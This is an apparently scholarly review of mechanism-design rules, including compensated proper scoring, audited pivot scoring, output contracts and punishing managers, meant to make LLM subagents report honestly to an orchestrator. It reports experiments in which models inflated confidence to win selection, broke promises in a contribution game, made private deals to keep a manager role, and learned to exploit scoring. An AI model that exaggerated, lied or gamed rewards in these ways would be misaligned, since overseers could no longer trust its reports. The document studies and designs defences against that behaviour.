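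To detect exaggeration, the researchers first ask the agent how likely its material is to be relevant, before describing any payoffs, and record the answer as its private belief. They then describe a payoff rule and ask the same model for a final report, keeping the material and evidence fixed. They also ask again with a neutral prompt to measure how much reports change without any incentive.

Suppose one place is left. A subagent believes its result has a 50% chance of being correct, and a rival has reported 60%. An accuracy score pays the subagent

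1 − (r − y)²

where r is its reported chance and y is 1 if the result is correct and 0 if not. On its own, this score makes honesty the best choice. Reporting 61% instead of 50% lowers the expected score by 0.11², or about 0.012 points. But the higher report also wins the place, which is worth a full point, so the lie pays. Raising the weight on accuracy doesn't solve the problem. The cost of a lie shrinks with the square of its size, while the gain from crossing the cutoff stays the same, so there is always some lie small enough to be worth telling when the race is close.

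One remedy, called compensated proper scoring, is to deduct the point that the winner gets for being chosen. The subagent's total then depends only on its accuracy score, which the lie lowers by 0.012 points. The rule comes from earlier work by Boutilier.

Audited pivot scoring adds a reward and a deduction. The subagent earns one point if its chosen result proves correct, which averages 0.5 points here. It also loses 0.6 points, the value that the displaced rival reported it would bring. This deduction is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves charge from the theory of truthful requests. Winning the place now brings an average loss of 0.1 points, so the lie lowers the subagent's score by about 0.112 points in total, nine times as much as under the simpler rule.

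The coordinator doesn't need to check every result. By default, it audits each one with a 30% probability, which it sets before receiving the reports. When it audits a result, it divides the accuracy score and any credit for a correct answer by 0.3. A score of 0.75 becomes 2.5 points with an audit and zero without one, so the average is still 0.75. Zhou and colleagues prove that an honest report is then the single best choice for an agent that maximises its expected payoff, provided the coordinator knows exactly how much the agent gains from being chosen.

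### Results with and without a calculator

In some conditions, the model had to judge the payoffs itself. In others, it could use a calculator that listed the expected payoff of each permitted report but did not mark the best one, and the model still chose what to submit. The table shows how far final reports were from the recorded beliefs, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also shows how many agents would have missed the cutoff with an honest report but exaggerated enough to cross it.

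| Payoff rule | Calculator | Average distance from belief | Crossed the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral second question | No | 0.185 | 0.0% |
| Point for being chosen | No | 0.387 | 95.8% |
| Point for being chosen, plus accuracy score | No | 0.225 | 51.6% |
| Point for being chosen, plus accuracy score | Yes | 0.325 | 75.3% |
| Compensated proper scoring | Yes | 0.007 | 2.1% |
| Audited pivot scoring | Yes | 0.014 | 0.8% |

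Offering a point for being chosen raised the models' reported confidence by an average of 0.218 over the neutral question. Adding the accuracy score cut this rise to 0.070, but about half of the agents below the cutoff still crossed it.

Under the same flawed rule, the models exaggerated more often when they had a calculator. The set-ups also differ in that the calculator restricts the models to a list of reports. Still, theory predicts this increase for a rule that rewards lying, because a table of payoffs makes the profitable lie easy to find. A more capable subagent could therefore be less honest under a badly designed rule.

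Audited pivot scoring did no better overall than the simpler compensated rule. The coordinator made the same choice it would have made with honest reports on 92.5% of questions under the simpler rule and 85.5% under audited pivot scoring. The audited rule produced slightly more accurate reports and fewer crossings. Its theoretical advantage appeared in replays where an optimising program, not a language model, chose the reports. When the researchers added random errors to the program's payoff calculations, the allocation changed in 11.2% of cases under the audited rule and 18.6% under the simpler one.

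Zhou and colleagues did not run either of the two successful rules without the calculator. The calculator also works out the payoffs from the recorded belief, so the model only has to pick the largest number in a table. The experiment therefore shows that models usually act on payoffs calculated for them, but not that a subagent would report truthfully after reading a description of the rule.

The rule is also sensitive to small errors in estimating the agent's benefit. In the replays, both rules reproduced the honest choice every time when the coordinator deducted the correct benefit. When the true benefit differed from the deducted amount by 5%, the audited rule reproduced the honest choice in 46.5% of cases and the simpler rule in about 15%. Nobody knows the right amount to deduct for a subagent whose tendency to seek selection comes from training.

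Rare audits also cause difficulty for a subagent that works on only one task, because the incentive is correct on average but payments may not average out over a single task. With a 10% audit rate, payments in the search task varied about 15 times as much as with full audits, and more than half of the rounds had no audit.

Applying audited pivot scoring to budgets would also require a change in timing. The coordinator audits the results it didn't choose as well as those it did, so every agent must finish its work first. If an orchestrator refuses to fund a security review, there is no review to audit. The rule therefore suits choosing between finished results better than deciding which tasks to fund.

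### Preferences that depend on the prompt

Truth-telling rules assume that the reporter has a true value to report. In the University of Hong Kong doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) argues that language models violate this assumption, because a model can rank the same outcomes differently under different prompts. Guo states a theorem that under a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, whatever the payments, some assignment of prompts makes lying profitable for at least one agent.

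The proof considers an agent that prefers plan A to plan B under its actual prompt but would prefer B under another. The agent lies by reporting the values it would have had under the other prompt. Suppose these are the values in points:

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| The subagent, under its actual prompt | 50 | 40 |
| The subagent, under the other prompt | 20 | 50 |
| All other subagents together | 30 | 10 |

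If the subagent is honest, plan A wins by 80 points to 50. The others would have chosen plan A anyway, so the standard rule charges the subagent nothing, and it gains 50 points. If it reports the values from the other prompt, plan B wins by 60 to 50. The others lose 20 points because of the lie, and the rule charges the subagent that amount. This leaves it with 40 − 20 = 20 points, so it does better by being honest.

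Guo's payment formula has the opposite sign. It charges the subagent the value the others actually get minus the most they could have had. In the example, the charge is −20, so the subagent receives 20 points for making the others worse off. Lying then earns it 60 points, compared with 50 for honesty.

The profitable lie in the proof depends on this reversed sign. With the standard sign, no lie can beat an honest report, so the proof doesn't refute the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule. The proof also assigns the agent one prompt before comparing honesty with lying. That prompt fixes the agent's values, so the rule's usual guarantee that lying can't beat honesty still applies.

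Prompt-dependence remains a practical problem because someone has to decide which prompt defines the true value. If an orchestrator asks a subagent for its value and later resumes it with new instructions, an honest first report may no longer describe what the subagent will pursue. If different people write the prompts for competing agents, those people, not the agents, stand to gain, so the rule should aim to elicit their values. The hardest case is when describing the payment rule changes the model's ranking of outcomes, because then the orchestrator can't discover a value that is independent of the rule.

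Guo recommends obviously strategy-proof rules instead. Under these rules, the worst result of being honest at each step is at least as good as the best result of deviating. One example is an auction with a rising price, where a bidder only has to decide whether the current price is still below what the item is worth to it. A model may find this easier to follow than a sealed bid. But every obviously strategy-proof rule is also strategy-proof in the ordinary sense, so it also requires a fixed preference.

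In a general suite of strategic games, error rates were up to 15.7% for GPT-4 and 12.7% for Claude 3 Opus, both now several generations old. The thesis presents these figures as rates of departure from honest play under truth-inducing rules, but they don't measure how often either model misreported under such a rule.

### Paying for results

An orchestrator that can measure results could pay for them without asking for a report. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, model an agent that secretly chooses which language model to use and how many tokens to use. The principal, who corresponds to the orchestrator, sees only the accuracy of the results and pays the agent a share of their value.

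Accuracy rises with tokens along a curve that levels off, as in ZEBRA. With a share α, the agent's payoff from spending x tokens is

αM(1 − e^(−kx)) − cx

where M is the model's highest possible accuracy, k is how quickly it gets there and c is the cost of a token. The agent does best to stop when one more token would cost as much as the agent's share of the improvement, which happens at

x = (1/k) ln(αMk/c)

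When an agent gets a larger share, it buys more tokens. It can also switch to a better, more expensive model because it keeps more of the extra value. A fuller version also includes the tokens that a model uses before it can produce any answer.

Sreenivas and Larson fitted the curves to real models. On mathematics problems, a small Llama model levelled off at 50% accuracy and a larger one at 82%. They set the larger model's price per token at four times the smaller one's. An agent maximising its payoff should switch to the larger model once its share reaches 36.7%. On these curves, the principal does best by offering exactly that share, which leaves it about 45 points of value per question. If the agent uses the smaller model, the most the principal can keep is 37 points, at a 14% share, so paying a subagent as little as it will accept can leave the principal worse off.

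The main simulations tested whether a bandit algorithm, a simple program that tries different options and increasingly favours those that earned high rewards, could find its best choices. The language models only answered the questions. After 2,000 rounds, the program switched to the larger Llama model at a share of 40.9%, and its results for other pairs of models were also generally close to the predictions. Because the program is designed to maximise its reward, these results show that the best response can be learned, but not that a language model would respond in the same way.

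In a smaller test, three language models made the choice. Each was instructed to maximise profit and shown the results of its last 20 decisions. All three chose the better model more often as their share rose, roughly as predicted, but two also chose it too often at low shares. All three set token budgets below the most profitable level, so a contract meant to encourage thorough work may produce less of it than the formula predicts.

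Such a contract removes the need for an honest report only where the orchestrator can score the result. The questions in these tests had known answers, but a security review has no known answer to score against. Scoring the review by the number of problems it lists would bring back the incentives that Holmstrom and Milgrom warned about.

### A manager with the power to punish

Punishment is another way to change a subordinate's payoff. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, tested it in a 20-round game with five agents. In each round, every agent receives 20 coins and decides how many to contribute to a common pot. The game multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally, so each contributed coin returns 0.32 coins to its contributor. The group does best if everyone contributes everything, but each agent earns more by keeping its coins.

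A manager sees what each agent contributed and can fine or reward agents. Qwen Plus never contributed without a manager, but it contributed in 56% to 76% of its rounds with one, depending on how the game appointed the manager. Even with a manager, 13% to 33% of its messages containing promises were false, meaning that it contributed much less than it had promised. Seyedin and colleagues conclude that governance can change what agents do but not whether they lie about it.

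Both halves of that conclusion are uncertain because the runs without a manager also had no communication, whereas agents in the runs with a manager could send public and private messages. In a separate experiment, full communication without a manager raised Qwen's cooperation to 62%, which is within the range that the researchers credit to managers. Grok 3's cooperation rose from 16% to 100% with a manager, but communication alone raised it from 4.5% to 95% in the separate experiment. Much of the apparent effect of punishment could therefore come from communication.

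Punishment might still deter false promises, even though they persisted when managers could fine agents. Managers could impose fines for any reason, and no rule attached a fine to breaking a promise. An agent that contributed enough to avoid a fine might have had nothing to lose by promising more. To test deterrence, researchers would have to hold communication constant and compare fines for low contributions with fines for false statements.

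Payoffs also affected the managers. When the position came with a salary of five coins a round, some models that had not previously made private deals to win or keep it began making them. Qwen's rate rose from 12 to 26 deals per 100 turns, while GPT-4o made none with or without the salary. An orchestrator that earns more by staying in charge could have a similar reason to trade budget for support if its subagents have a say in whether it stays.

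### Credit for accurate progress reports

An accuracy score like the one in audited pivot scoring could also reward honest progress reports. Suppose a security subagent reports the chance that its review covers every file, and the harness later checks the claim against the tool record. If the subagent's actual estimate is 40%, reporting 40% earns an average of 0.76 points, while reporting 90% earns an average of 0.51.

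The orchestrator would have to keep this credit separate from its budget decisions. If any report of 80% or more earned the subagent a benefit worth half a point, a subagent that exaggerated from 40% to 80% would lose 0.16 points of accuracy and gain 0.5. An accuracy score alone was also too weak to stop the agents competing for two places from exaggerating.

Rewarding accurate reports also doesn't encourage subagents to do the work. A subagent that reads no files and reports a 0% chance of full coverage gets a perfect score. It would score lower if it read most of the files and honestly reported that it was unsure whether it had missed any. The orchestrator therefore needs to reward verified results separately, by enough that a subagent scores higher for doing the work than for correctly predicting that it won't be done.

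### Points, training and selection

The incentive for a short-lived subagent could be points described in the prompt, rewards during training, or a record that affects which agents a developer uses in future.

The experiments on language models tested only payoffs or preferences that the researchers had written into the prompt. Zhou and colleagues found that points can change a model's reports within a single task, even though the model can never exchange them for anything. The points work because the prompt makes them the model's goal, but a prompt can also simply ask for an accurate answer. Under the neutral question, no agent below the cutoff exaggerated enough to cross it. An orchestrator that writes its subagents' prompts could therefore first leave out any benefit from a high report, before trying to offset that benefit with charges. None of these experiments compared a truth-inducing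 rule with a plain instruction to be honest.

Training rewards could have a more lasting effect, because they change the model itself. A developer could train subagents on many tasks, penalizing padding and rewarding accurate reports, and the resulting habits would carry over to new subagents without any mention of points. The bandit algorithms in the contract study learned from rewards, but they were not language models. Højmark and colleagues showed that training can make a model's honesty depend on what it expects a grader to want. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, training on rewards alone taught a small model to exploit the scoring. Both results suggest that training rewards could strongly influence subagents and that mistakes in the rule would do serious harm.

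Future selection can work even if subagents don't respond to incentives. If a developer audits the reports from several prompts and keeps the prompt whose reports were most accurate, reports improve on average even if no subagent knows about the audits. The developer credits the accuracy to the combination of model and prompt, which can be reused after any single subagent finishes. The developer has to select on audited accuracy rather than reported success.

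None of the studies tested this kind of selection. The closest evidence comes from elections in the game by Seyedin and colleagues, where agents voted on whether to keep their manager. Groups running on a single model never replaced the manager in 27 elections, and mixed groups did so 8.3% of the time. Selection by other agents may therefore put little pressure on a poor performer, and a developer or a fixed rule in the harness could be stricter.

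Researchers could use the charge on token requests to test whether points in a prompt influence a model's behavior. They could give a model the earlier example, where the best request is 42,000 tokens, then lower the overrun charge from five points per token to two, which reduces the best request to 30,000. A model that acts on the points should reduce its request by about 12,000 tokens, while one that reports a habitual figure would give the same answer both times. Researchers could also repeat the test without a calculator and compare the results with those from a plain request for an honest estimate, to see whether the rule adds anything to the instruction.
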